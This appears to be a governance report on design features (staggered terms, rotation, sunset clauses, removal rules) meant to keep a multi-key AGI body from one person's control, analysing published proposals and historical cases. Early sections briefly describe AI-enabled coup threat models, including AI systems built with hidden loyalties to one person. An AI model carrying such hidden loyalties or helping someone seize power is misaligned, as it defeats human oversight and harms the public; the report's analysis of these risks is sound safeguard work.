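# Design features meant to keep a multi-key AGI body from falling under one person's control

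## How one member can come to control a body with many keys

A multi-key AGI body is a board, council or consortium in which no member can authorise a major act without the consent of a set number of others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful intellectual work at least as well as people. A body that controlled AGI would decide when to start a large training run and what goals developers should train the system to pursue. It would hold the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers could run the model. The body would also decide whether the public, an army or a government department may use the system, and for what purposes.

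A key is a member's power to consent or refuse, and can take the form of a vote, a signature or a share of a cryptographic secret. The threshold is the number of keys needed to act, written k of n. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for example, nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

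No multi-key body controls AGI today. Some people support the idea, partly because governments may take a larger role in AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. It also cites a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a project would raise the question of how many people should be in charge.

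### Why a threshold looks safer than one commander

Even dictators depend on soldiers to obey, civil servants to process orders and workers to turn up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would remove this dependence. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into one generation of systems, which would then pass them to the next. Or a few officials could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into other people's computers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise an army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed.

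If subordinates can no longer refuse orders, someone else must be able to, and a threshold gives that power to the people at the top by requiring several keyholders to agree. Forethought's 2026 proposal adds a political reason to prefer several governments to one. Each government would fear being disempowered by the others, so it would probably demand checks from the start. Few leaders of democracies want to rule as autocrats, so the median leader of several is also less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random.

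Simple arithmetic shows the appeal of a body with many keys. If any given person would go along with a serious abuse one time in ten, a single commander would fail one time in ten. If nine members decide independently, the chance that six or more of them would fail is about 1 in 15,600.

That figure holds only if the members decide independently. Under the body's 6-of-9 rule, a chair who has already decided to abuse its power needs five more keys. If the other eight members judge for themselves, the chair succeeds about once in 2,300 attempts. If three of the eight are loyalists who do as the chair asks, the chance rises to 8 percent, and with four it is about a third. With five loyalists, the chair is certain to succeed without breaking the rule.

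A member can gain the power to block the body's decisions before gaining the power to make them. If a decision needs six of nine keys, four are enough to stop it, so a chair with three loyalists can block a shutdown, or a vote to remove the chair, if those require the same threshold.

Personalization is the process by which one member of a shared leadership comes to control it in fact, whatever its rules say. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) treat it as a gradual concentration of authority that can happen in any type of regime. *Consolidation of Power in Authoritarian Regimes* (Mitrokhina 2018) lists several signs that political scientists look for: high office depends on loyalty to the leader, the leader controls appointments to the ruling party's executive committee, that committee merely approves the leader's decisions, and the leader personally commands the security services. A multi-key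 body could show all of these signs while still requiring the same number of keys to act.

### Packing, rigging and circumventing

In *Iron Cage in an Iron Fist* (2003), the political scientist Dan Slater identified three ways a leader can take over an organisation that looks too strong for any one person to control. He drew them from Malaysia under Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister from 1981 to 2003. Packing means filling top posts with loyalists and purging rivals. Rigging means changing rules and procedures so that nobody can contest the leadership. Circumventing means setting up other channels for decisions and money, so that rivals keep their offices but lose influence.

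Mahathir's rule was contested at first. In 1987 the ruling party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), split into two blocs of nearly equal size. Cultural Survival, an advocacy group, reported that barely more than half the delegates backed the incumbent leadership in the party election that April. Slater (2015) recounts in *Malaysia's mess is Mahathir-made* how Mahathir responded with a police operation that imprisoned and intimidated political rivals.

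*Personalisation of power, neoliberalism and the production of corruption* (Ahmad Khair, Haniffa and colleagues, 2017) reports that Mahathir, Malaysia's prime minister, gave the most important cabinet posts to loyalists and in 1998 also held the home and finance ministries himself. The rules of his party, UMNO, were rigged in the leadership's favour. Fulcrum's *From the Fringes of Defeat* describes a rule change in December 1998 that let the leadership delay party elections by 18 months, and a system of bonuses and quotas that helped to keep the top posts uncontested. After 1987, the UMNO presidency went uncontested for 31 years.

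Mahathir circumvented Anwar Ibrahim, the finance minister, who opposed using public funds to bail out favoured companies. He appointed an ally, Daim Zainuddin, who acted as a "virtual finance minister", and kept direct control of discretionary funds that could pay for the bailouts. Anwar lost office in 1998 and went to prison. The cabinet kept meeting throughout these years, though a scholar quoted by Ahmad Khair and colleagues was already calling it a rubber stamp in 1992.

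Slater concluded from this that a highly institutionalised organisation can make personalization easier. A disciplined party with a capable bureaucracy is worth capturing because whoever captures it can use it effectively. The same would be true of a body with excellent control over its weights and data centres. But Malaysia is only one case, and it is hard to generalise from because UMNO's institutions existed largely to keep opponents of the regime in check. Founders who design a body to restrain its own leader should start from a better position.

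A demanding voting rule may not help much, since one did not protect UMNO later. The party's constitution required a two-thirds vote for amendments, but in May 2022 a meeting of 2,586 delegates agreed to postpone party elections until after the next general election, which raised the longest possible term from 54 months to 66. Fulcrum notes that members of the party's supreme council were keen to keep their own positions. The extension benefited them too, so they could vote for it without being loyal to the president.

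A leader can also circumvent colleagues less openly, by creating new groups whose work overlaps with theirs. Gueorguiev (2018), in *Dictator's Shadow*, applies Slater's three routes to Xi Jinping and counts twelve leadership posts held by Xi, five of them created in his first term. Xi did not seize senior colleagues' existing portfolios, but the new groups overlapped with them, and nothing in the party's rules discouraged the practice. The chair of an AGI body could similarly create a "rapid deployment cell" or a "security access programme" to run the most capable model day to day, while the nine keyholders continue to vote on training runs.

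Six features recur in proposals to prevent capture. Each works mainly against one or two of Slater's routes.

| Feature | Main route it should block | How it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms (fixed terms that end in different years) | Packing | Few seats fall vacant in any one year, so a leader needs years to fill six of nine |
| Independent appointing constituencies (different governments, legislatures or courts choose the members) | Packing | The leader chooses few members or none |
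| Rotation (the chair or a seat passes to someone else after a fixed time) | Rigging | The leadership changes on a set date, even if no challenger dares to stand |
| Incompatibility rule (a bar on holding two named offices at once) | Circumventing | The chair has no security force or ministry through which to act alone |
| Sunset clauses (powers end on a set date unless renewed) | Circumventing | Authority to act without the full body lapses unless members renew it |
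| Protected removal procedures | Packing and rigging | The leader cannot dismiss a member for refusing, and members keep a workable way to dismiss the leader |

A feature that blocks one route to control can leave others open. Staggered terms slow a leader who wants to pack the body, but they don't stop one who can persuade enough members to abolish them, and they don't affect decisions that never reach the body. Mahathir used all three routes, often at the same time.

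### Why the historical record is hard to read

It is hard to test these features by comparing how often shared leaderships with and without them fell under one person, because leaders influence the rules they live under. A weak leader needs colleagues' support and so accepts constraints that a strong leader would refuse or remove. Where staggered terms and durable shared rule occur together, both may therefore result from a leader who was never strong enough to dominate.

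Political scientists call institutions endogenous because they come out of the same struggle for power they are supposed to regulate. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) concludes that formal institutions in dictatorships cannot be taken at face value, and that a theory has to explain why anyone complies with them. It cites Svolik's count of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008, of which about two-thirds broke official rules or established conventions and about one-third involved open violence.

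Power can stay shared even without formal rules. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model, by Acemoglu and co-authors, in which any subgroup stronger than the remaining members can expel them. A group of two never lasts, because the stronger member expels the weaker. Three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 do last, because none is stronger than the other two combined, and if two expelled the third, the stronger of the pair would then expel the other. If a fourth member with a strength of 10 joins, the original three have a combined strength of 12 and expel the newcomer, even though the newcomer is the strongest individual. If the original three governed under a rotation rule, a historian might well credit the rule for keeping them together, although the balance of strength would have done so anyway.

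Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, describes how the struggle unfolds over time. A leader can use the position to gain power at the ruling coalition's expense, and the coalition can threaten a coup to deter this. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, extend the account to governing councils, parties and legislatures. Allies have a usable threat only while they could govern without the ruler, which requires the ruler's share of total power, λ, to be less than 1 − κ, where κ is the share needed to govern. If governing takes 60 percent of all power, a ruler with 30 percent needs allies and can be replaced. Above 40 percent, no rival coalition can reach 60, and above 60 percent, the ruler needs no allies. Boix and Svolik infer that rulers will abandon power-sharing institutions when the balance moves sharply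 in their favour.

They tested this with data on legislatures in dictatorships, using the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as stand-ins for shifts in power. Both affected whether a dictatorship had a legislature, in the direction they had predicted. The measures are indirect, and each could affect legislatures for other reasons, so the result only moderately supports the theory.

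Gehlbach and colleagues also present a model, based on work by the economist Roger Myerson, that shows which leaders can gain from binding themselves. A leader needs the help of two supporters in two successive crises and promises to pay both after the first. With only one supporter, the leader survives a crisis with probability λ (Boix and Svolik use the letter differently). A council lets each supporter see whether the leader has paid the other, so both can withdraw if the leader cheats either one.

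Suppose that a supporter loses 3 each time they help, and that survival is worth 4 to each supporter and 5 to the leader. When λ is below 0.6, the leader keeps the promise even without a council, because losing one supporter is too dangerous. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the promise is believable only with a council. Above 0.75, the supporters will help in the second crisis whatever the leader did to either of them, so the council adds nothing. In general, if a supporter loses c by helping, and survival is worth r to each supporter and R to the leader, the leader benefits from a council only when λ is between (R − (2c − r))/R and c/r. A comparison of leaders with and without councils is therefore partly a comparison of leaders of different strength.

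Scholars disagree about how much authoritarian institutions matter in their own right. *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism* (2013) presents two theoretical critiques, according to which these institutions merely reflect deeper political, social or economic relations. Meng (2020) argues that they do have an effect of their own, but only when they change who holds power. The models support a middle position. In Myerson's middle band, the council limits what the leader can get away with because it makes a breach visible to people who can punish it, but it has no such effect where nobody can.

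This selection problem usually makes a feature look more effective than it is, because the leaders who live under constraints are disproportionately those who could not have dominated anyway. It can also make a feature look less effective than it is. Founders who already fear a particular strongman may write the strictest rules, and those rules will then have the worst record.

AGI could also shift the balance of power while the body is operating. If AI systems can replace soldiers, officials and engineers, as Forethought expects, a leader's share of power could rise from 30 percent to 60 percent with no change in the rules or membership. In most historical bodies, members had outside support that a leader could not replace so quickly.

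### Four grades of evidence

The most useful evidence comes from changes that the leader did not choose, such as a death, a court ruling, or a rule that an outside authority imposed on strong and weak leaders alike. Cases in which a leader tried to break a rule and failed are also valuable, especially if the leader had been winning until then. A correlation alone between a design feature and shared power is much weaker evidence.

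This report gives each feature one of four grades, based on the evidence for using it in a body that controls AGI. A feature is *supported* if there are results from many cases, at least one comparison separates the feature's effect from the leader's strength, and its mechanism would still operate when AI does much of the work. It is *supported under conditions* if good evidence shows it working only in identifiable circumstances that founders could reproduce, such as when members have a power base outside the body. It is *contested* if sound studies or well-documented cases conflict, or if the leader's initial weakness explains its record equally well. It is *untested* if the case for it rests on reasoning, analogy or a draft treaty, with no record of how it held up against a leader determined to get around it.

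## What published AGI proposals say about terms, appointments and removal

Proposals for AGI bodies contain far more about who gets a vote than about how long the voters serve or who can dismiss them. None of the several detailed proposals staggers its members' terms. Only one sets a fixed term for anyone, and it applies to an administrator who works for the keyholders.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), an early proposal, has no board or other governing body, no voting rule and no terms of office. It proposes a treaty that would give a single facility the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic that training takes) everywhere else. The plan covers biometric locks, background checks and prison for leakers. It also calls for ways to abort a training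 run that shows dangerous capabilities, but it does not specify who would give the order.

### Who would choose the keyholders

The proposal that goes furthest on voting is Forethought's 2026 plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", by the philosopher William MacAskill. It takes much of its structure from Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founders would be five countries that already share sensitive information (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Any country that provides more than 1 percent of the investment would have a representative on the board of governors. Companies could buy shares but would not get a vote.

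Many constituencies would therefore appoint governors, and no government could choose another's representative, which would make the board hard to pack. But MacAskill doesn't specify how each government would pick its governor, so a president or prime minister could presumably appoint and replace one at will. Anyone who controlled the US government would also control the American key, which carries 52 percent of the equity.

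*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also makes governments the keyholders, but its draft treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only if both agreed, a 2-of-2 threshold. Neither government could pack the council, because neither would choose the other's member. The council would appoint a Director-General to run a technical body that monitors chips and training. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and that limit would need written approval at the training site from both an American and a Chinese inspector, again a 2-of-2 threshold.

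Control by one person is harder to prevent in a national project, because one president may nominate everybody. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of civilian technical experts. Congress would give the board the legal power to approve or refuse the project's main steps. She contrasts it with the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised the US president on atomic energy. Four physicists advised that committee, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding.

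She models appointments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates reactors, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members of the safety board, the Senate confirms them by majority vote, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates.

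On an AGI board with the same rules, a president could fill three of five seats with party colleagues. Hastings-Woodhouse would leave reversible decisions, such as approving a new evaluation method, to a simple majority, so those three votes would be enough. She wants a supermajority for riskier steps, such as resuming training after a pause, but gives no number. The president's party would need one more vote if the threshold were four of five, but none if it were 60 percent. A president could also get around the party limit by nominating a sympathetic independent.

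Whoever decided which candidates were qualified could have as much influence over the board as those who nominated them. Nuclear safety is an established profession, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nobody agrees on who counts as an expert in large-scale AI risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in that field.

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups gives the legislature a larger role. Its authors would prefer to avoid a single national project, because the government and army would then depend on one supplier whose systems nobody else could reliably audit for hidden loyalties. If a government creates one anyway, they want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it. In a footnote, they suggest that the legislature could approve appointments to the top posts and removals from them. Especially important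 decisions could require the consent of several top officials or of the legislature.

The three main US bills on frontier AI don't include a multi-key board, at least as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes them. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, in effect putting the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

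The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The power to issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. The secretary would hold this single key, and the president can replace the secretary at will. That may be reasonable for a regulator of private companies, which can appeal to courts and Congress, but it would be a poor model for a body that controlled AGI itself.

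### How the United States could reach two-thirds alone

In MacAskill's proposed Intelsat for AGI, the United States gets 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders share 15 percent. Another 10 percent goes to countries in good standing, which are those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Non-founding countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Votes are proportional to equity. Major decisions need a two-thirds majority, but most others need only a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. MacAskill accepts this in order to secure American participation.

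If countries buy all of the last block, which is 23 percent of the equity, the United States has 52 percent of the votes. It needs almost 15 percentage points more to pass a major decision, and the other eight founders have barely enough votes to supply them if they all agree. But companies' shares carry no votes. If those shares are left out of the count and companies buy the whole block, only 77 percent of the equity carries votes. The United States would then hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, and could pass any major decision alone.

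The United States would reach two-thirds of the vote if companies owned 22 of the 23 percentage points, because its 52 points are exactly two-thirds of the remaining 78. This could happen even if companies bought less, because nobody can vote with an unsold share either. On the project's first day, before anyone has bought into the last block, the United States would already have 67.5 percent.

The figure could be even higher. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and some countries in good standing would not be members. If the 10 percent set aside for these countries carries no votes, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies bought just 12 of the 23 points.

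| Who owns the last 23 percent | US share of votes if the 10 percent block votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries and companies own half each | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies own all of it, or nobody has bought any | 67.5% | 77.6% |

A rule in MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this. A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders however large its share became. The draft treaty text omits the requirement for the founders' agreement, along with the split weights and kill switches that appear in the summary.

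The omission matters because the treaty's list of major decisions includes amending the treaty, judging whether a country is in good standing and excluding a would-be member. A US government with two-thirds of the votes could therefore turn away the countries whose purchases would dilute its share, and then rewrite the rules, without breaking the treaty. In Slater's terms, it would be packing the membership and then rigging the procedures.

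MacAskill presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. Drafters could easily close this gap by copying the founders' test into the treaty, or by always counting votes out of 100, so that unsold and company-owned shares have the same effect as votes against. Counting out of 100 could cause deadlock, however. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes and companies owned the whole last block, the United States and seven other founders would have only 65.1 percent. They would need votes from either the eighth founder or some of the countries in good standing.

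Neither repair would let the other members overrule the United States. Together they hold at most 48 percent of the vote, so they can't pass even an ordinary decision against American opposition. Enforcing the agreement is also a major decision, so the United States could block enforcement against itself. If one person came to dominate the US government, the partners could block some of that person's plans but could not remove the person or impose a penalty.

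### Powers that the votes do not cover

The partners would then have to depend on physical controls, namely the 6-of-9 lock on the weights and the data-centre kill switches, which the leaders of all nine founders can access. MacAskill intends both as protection if the American government takes over the data centres once AGI exists.

Splitting the weights protects a model only while it is in storage. Once six founders had let engineers load a decrypted copy in the United States, where half of the project's computing power would be, the other founders could no longer use their shares of the secret to restrain that copy. A kill switch could still stop it, if the switch worked from abroad and the host government had not disconnected it. MacAskill leaves open whether one founder could use the switch alone. If so, the body would need six keys to start a model and only one to stop it. That would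 be a strong defence against a takeover, but any founder could also threaten a shutdown to extract concessions.

Ordinary decisions are another way around the threshold. The treaty's list of major decisions covers deployment, the release of weights, the choice of developer and limits on the AI's goals, but not the start of a training run or the choice of the project's senior staff. Access to a model inside the project is on the list only if "deployment" includes internal use. Anything off the list needs only a simple majority, so the United States can decide it alone. MacAskill would require a two-thirds vote on a responsible scaling policy, which ties a developer's safety measures to what its models can do, and a strict policy could limit some of these choices.

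Hastings-Woodhouse's board would vote more often. A supermajority would have to agree before pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), before the later stages, before staff used the model internally, and before the model gained access to new systems or data. But she would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to other officials. A president who wanted to use a safe, obedient model against political opponents might therefore never need the board's consent.

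Hastings-Woodhouse sets this limit to keep the board from accumulating too much power. She acknowledges that safety and strategy overlap in practice, and she treats the concentration of power as a serious matter outside the scope of her report. Her board is a promising check on reckless development, but a country worried about a power-seeking president would have to widen the board's authority considerably.

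Hastings-Woodhouse would also let the president halt training alone, through a designated member of staff. Giving one person the power to stop training is safer than giving them the power to start it, but a president could still keep the project closed until the board approved something else. She does not settle whether the board could lift a presidential halt.

Technical staff could order a pause through the same designated colleague, a role that would rotate among senior employees. More senior people would have to approve any extension, perhaps after the first hour, and the board would make the final decision. As under a sunset clause, the pause would expire unless extended, and training would then resume.

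Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. This is the most precise sunset clause in any of the proposals, although it does not stop the Director-General from issuing the same change again after it lapses.

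Some of the Director-General's other powers need no active approval. The technical body can exempt activities that the Director-General deems safe, even if they involve training runs that would otherwise be banned, and an exemption stands unless a council member vetoes it. A busy or badly informed government could therefore allow an exemption simply by not responding. The Director-General can also create and disband technical divisions, so an ambitious one could use a milder version of Xi Jinping's method of setting up new groups alongside existing ones.

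Military force would give a leader the most direct way around any board, and Forethought's coup report has the most specific proposals for preventing this. It suggests that junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general would still need human subordinates. Alternatively, several people could have to approve any order to a large group, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. The report also proposes keeping a project's executives off the team that gets early access to powerful hacking capabilities, because executives are well placed to build hidden loyalties into a model. This resembles an incompatibility rule for staff, but none of the proposals bars the head of the body from also holding a security post.

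### How long members would serve and who could dismiss them

The only fixed term is in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose Director-General would serve four years, renewable once. The council can recall the Director-General, but all of its active decisions require consensus, so a recall would presumably need both governments to agree. A Director-General who secretly favoured one government could stay in office as long as that government blocked the recall.

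The fixed term is therefore a stronger check on the Director-General than the power of recall. Reappointment also needs both governments' consent, so either could end the Director-General's tenure after four years by withholding it, and nobody could serve more than eight. Four years would be a long wait during rapid AI progress, though each government could veto the technical body's decisions in the meantime.

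Hastings-Woodhouse sets no terms of office for her board. By law, members of the two US agencies she uses as models serve staggered five-year terms, but she adopts only their appointment process. She also sets no rule for removing members, and her board would have only as much protection from the president as US courts still allow such agencies.

Forethought's suggestion that removals require legislative approval would fill part of this gap, since a president acting alone could not dismiss a keyholder who refused an order. The same rule could protect a project director who had taken control and whose allies held a majority in the legislature. The footnote does not specify who may propose a removal or how large a majority must approve it, and the rule's effect would depend heavily on both.

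MacAskill's governors also have no terms, and he provides no way to remove them. This is less serious than it would be on a national board, because each government can presumably recall its own governor. His treaty, like the original Intelsat agreement, is an interim arrangement that members must replace within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. It makes no provision for a missed deadline. If the interim rules continued, the United States could keep its 52 percent by refusing every proposed replacement.

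Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes designing a template for a government-led project with boards that represent several groups, oversight that works under secrecy rules, sunset clauses and compulsory external audits. The rationale is that a government would probably create such a project during a crisis and use whatever plan was already available. Existing plans contain plenty of guidance on appointments but very little on terms or removal.

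In the table, "specified" means a proposal contains a rule that founders could copy into a treaty or statute. "Mentioned" means it suggests the feature without details, or applies it only to staff or to part of the arrangement. The eight-year limit on the Director-General counts as rotation because the office passes to someone else after a fixed time.

| Proposed body | Staggered terms | Independent appointing constituencies | Rotation | Incompatibility rule | Sunset clause | Protected removal procedures |
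|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (2023) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Coup-proofed national project (2025) | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned |
| Civilian expert board for a US project (2025) | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| US–China council and Director-General (2025) | Absent | Specified | Specified | Absent | Specified | Specified |
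| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Absent | Specified | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Template for a government-led project | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |

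## Staggered terms

Staggered terms limit how fast a leader can pack a body, because seats become vacant one after another. If all nine members of an AGI body left office on the same day, whoever chose their successors could replace the whole body at once.

If a body has n seats with T-year terms and evenly spaced expiry dates, one seat falls vacant every T/n years. An appointer who takes office just before an expiry can fill m seats in (m − 1)T/n years, while one who takes office just after an expiry needs mT/n years. Both figures assume that nobody leaves early and that the appointer fills every vacancy with a loyalist.

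The US Federal Reserve's board has seven members with 14-year terms. According to the Federal Reserve, one term ends on January 31 of each even-numbered year, and the long, staggered terms are meant to help insulate the board from day-to-day political pressure. A majority takes four seats, so an appointer needs between 6 and 8 years. Presidents take office in January of odd-numbered years, so a one-term president would fill only two seats, and the fourth expiry comes about seven years after the inauguration. Wilcox (2026) notes in *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have For Cause Protection* that a two-term president might seem sure of a majority with at least a year left in office.

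The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms. If the terms were evenly spaced, a president would need 2.8 to 4.2 years to gain three seats, depending on when they took office. The actual terms end in five consecutive years, followed by two years in which none ends (FTC, 2018), so gaining three seats can take from two to five years.

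In an AGI body with nine seats and a threshold of six keys, the time one person needs to gain control depends on the length of the terms. Gaining the four keys needed to block a decision takes less time.

| Body | Seats needed | Time to gain them |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board (7 seats, 14-year terms) | 4, a majority | 6 to 8 years |
| FTC (5 seats, 7-year terms), if evenly spaced | 3, a majority | 2.8 to 4.2 years |
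| FTC, on its actual dates | 3, a majority | 2 to 5 years |
| AGI body (9 seats, 9-year terms) | 4, to block | 3 to 4 years |
| AGI body (9 seats, 9-year terms) | 6, to act | 5 to 6 years |
| AGI body (9 seats, 6-year terms) | 4, to block | 2 to 2.7 years |
| AGI body (9 seats, 6-year terms) | 6, to act | 3.3 to 4 years |

Staggered terms matter most where one person appoints every member, as a president might in a national project. If Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board copied the five seats and five-year terms of its two model agencies, a president could fill three seats in two to three years and a fourth in three to four years, all within one presidential term.

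A leader who inherits allies may need less time, depending on when the allies' terms end. Suppose a leader starts with two allies on the nine-seat body with nine-year terms. If the allies' seats expire last, the leader needs four more allies and can appoint them in three to four years. If the allies' seats expire first, the leader uses the first two appointments to replace them and still needs five to six years in total.

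### Starting the first cycle

A new body cannot give all its founding members full terms, because those terms would end together. The US Federal Trade Commission's founding statute gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years. When Congress reorganised the Federal Reserve's board in the 1930s, the Federal Reserve Act required the president to set the new members' first terms at up to 14 years, so that no more than one would end in any two-year period. A nine-seat AGI body could start with terms of one to nine years.

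An existing body can also switch to staggered terms. Under the International Science Council's *Proposal for transition to staggered ISC Governing Board terms of office* (2023), half of the board would leave in January 2025 and the other half in October 2026. A nominations committee would decide which members to invite to stay longer, and these could include members in their second and normally final term.

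Whoever assigns the first terms can give the longest ones to allies. The FTC statute left this choice to the president. Founders of an AGI body could instead have its first members draw lots, as the first US senators did in 1789.

Drawing lots would not help if one leader had picked all nine founding members. With first terms of one to nine years, those members would still hold at least six keys until the end of the fourth year, and the four needed to block decisions until the end of the sixth. Staggering would then protect a captured body from correction. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) similarly describes how a president and Congress who expect to lose power can deliberately create a commission and fill it with sympathetic people to protect their policies well into the next presidency.

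### What shortens the delay

Members often resign. At both the Federal Reserve and the FTC, a replacement serves only the rest of the departing member's term. This keeps the terms staggered, but the president still fills the seat early. In a nine-seat body with staggered nine-year terms, one term expires each year. If one member also resigned every two years, an appointer could gain six seats in about four years.

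The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, gives several reasons why Federal Reserve governors rarely serve the full 14 years. Most are appointed to finish somebody else's term. Many are professors who would lose tenure if they stayed away from their universities for more than two or three years. An AGI body that recruited academics or company researchers might have the same trouble keeping them for nine years.

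Partial terms can also make members more dependent on the appointer. A Federal Reserve governor who has served a full term cannot be reappointed and so has no reason to court the president, but one who starts with a partial term can hope for a full one afterwards. Conversable Economist's *Turnover on the Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2014) gives the example of Alan Greenspan, who joined in 1987 to finish a term that ended in 1992 and then received a 14-year term. A bar on all reappointments would remove this incentive.

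Dismissing members can remove the delay that staggered terms create. Kettl (2026) recounts in *Slaughter and the expansion of presidential power* that Trump fired two Democratic FTC commissioners in 2025 before their terms were over.

A leader can also add seats. If the threshold stays at six keys, six new seats filled with loyalists are enough to take control immediately. If the threshold is always two-thirds of the seats, a leader needs 18 new seats with no allies on the original nine, six with four allies, and three with five. Argentina's president Carlos Menem enlarged the Supreme Court from five seats to nine in 1990, and Hungary's ruling party, Fidesz, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 in 2011. Franklin Roosevelt tried to enlarge the US Supreme Court in 1937 and failed. Long terms did not protect against these plans, because the plans did not require any sitting judge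 to leave.

Leaving seats empty can help a leader whose nominees would be rejected. Suppose the threshold is two-thirds of the members in office, and the leader has four allies among nine. If three opponents leave and nobody replaces them, the four allies are two-thirds of the remaining six. A fixed threshold of six keys prevents this, but with four seats empty, the body could not authorise anything, including a shutdown if that also needed six keys.

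US commissions have come close to this kind of paralysis. Devins and Lewis describe the Federal Election Commission at the end of 2007, when three of its six members held temporary appointments, two were serving beyond their terms and one seat was vacant. A Senate dispute over one nominee threatened to leave it without a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could not issue new rules while one of its three seats was empty. *The Problem of Federal Reserve Governance* (Conti-Brown, 2020) finds that political disputes have recently increased vacancies at the Federal Reserve.

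A holdover rule reduces this risk by letting members stay after their terms end until their successors take over. The Federal Reserve and the FTC have one. If someone other than the leader must confirm new members, the rule also lengthens the delay, because a member whose term has ended can stay as long as the confirmers reject the leader's choices.

### How long US presidents have waited

Devins and Lewis initially suspected that staggered terms hardly constrained presidents, because commissioners seemed to leave so often that a new president could quickly appoint a majority. They tested this by measuring how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain control of twelve independent commissions. Their data had 90 observations, each covering one commission during one president's first term.

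The delays were longer than expected. On average, presidents needed nine or ten months to get a majority from their own party and 26 months to appoint a majority themselves. They appointed a majority in 90 percent of cases, and most of the exceptions were presidencies that did not last a full term.

A president who succeeded someone from the same party had a party majority within one or two months, while one who took over from the other party needed 13 or 14. Outgoing presidents usually gave their own partisans the seats that would last longest, so after a change of party the first vacancies tended to be seats the new president's party already held. Opposition commissioners also stayed longer after such a change, leaving on average about four and a half months before their terms ended, compared with 11 months for members of the president's party.

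Presidents waited longer for party majorities as the parties moved apart. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush took an average of 20 months to get them, partly because the Senate was slower to confirm nominees. But Devins and Lewis argue that polarization made a majority more useful once a president had one, because commissioners had become more likely to agree with a president of their own party.

The relevant delay for an AGI body depends on why its members would obey. If they vote with their party, it is the nine or ten months. But a leader who wants help seizing power probably needs personal loyalists, because party colleagues whom a predecessor chose might refuse. In that case the 26 months is a better guide, although a president's own appointees may refuse too.

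This is fairly good evidence about delay. Both strong and weak presidents inherited the commissions' rules, and Devins and Lewis's party-majority figures leave out presidents who were in office when a commission was created. Leaders choosing their own constraints is therefore less of a problem here than it is for dictatorships. However, there is no comparison group of commissions without staggered terms, and some of the delay came from the Senate's power over appointments, party limits and protection against dismissal.

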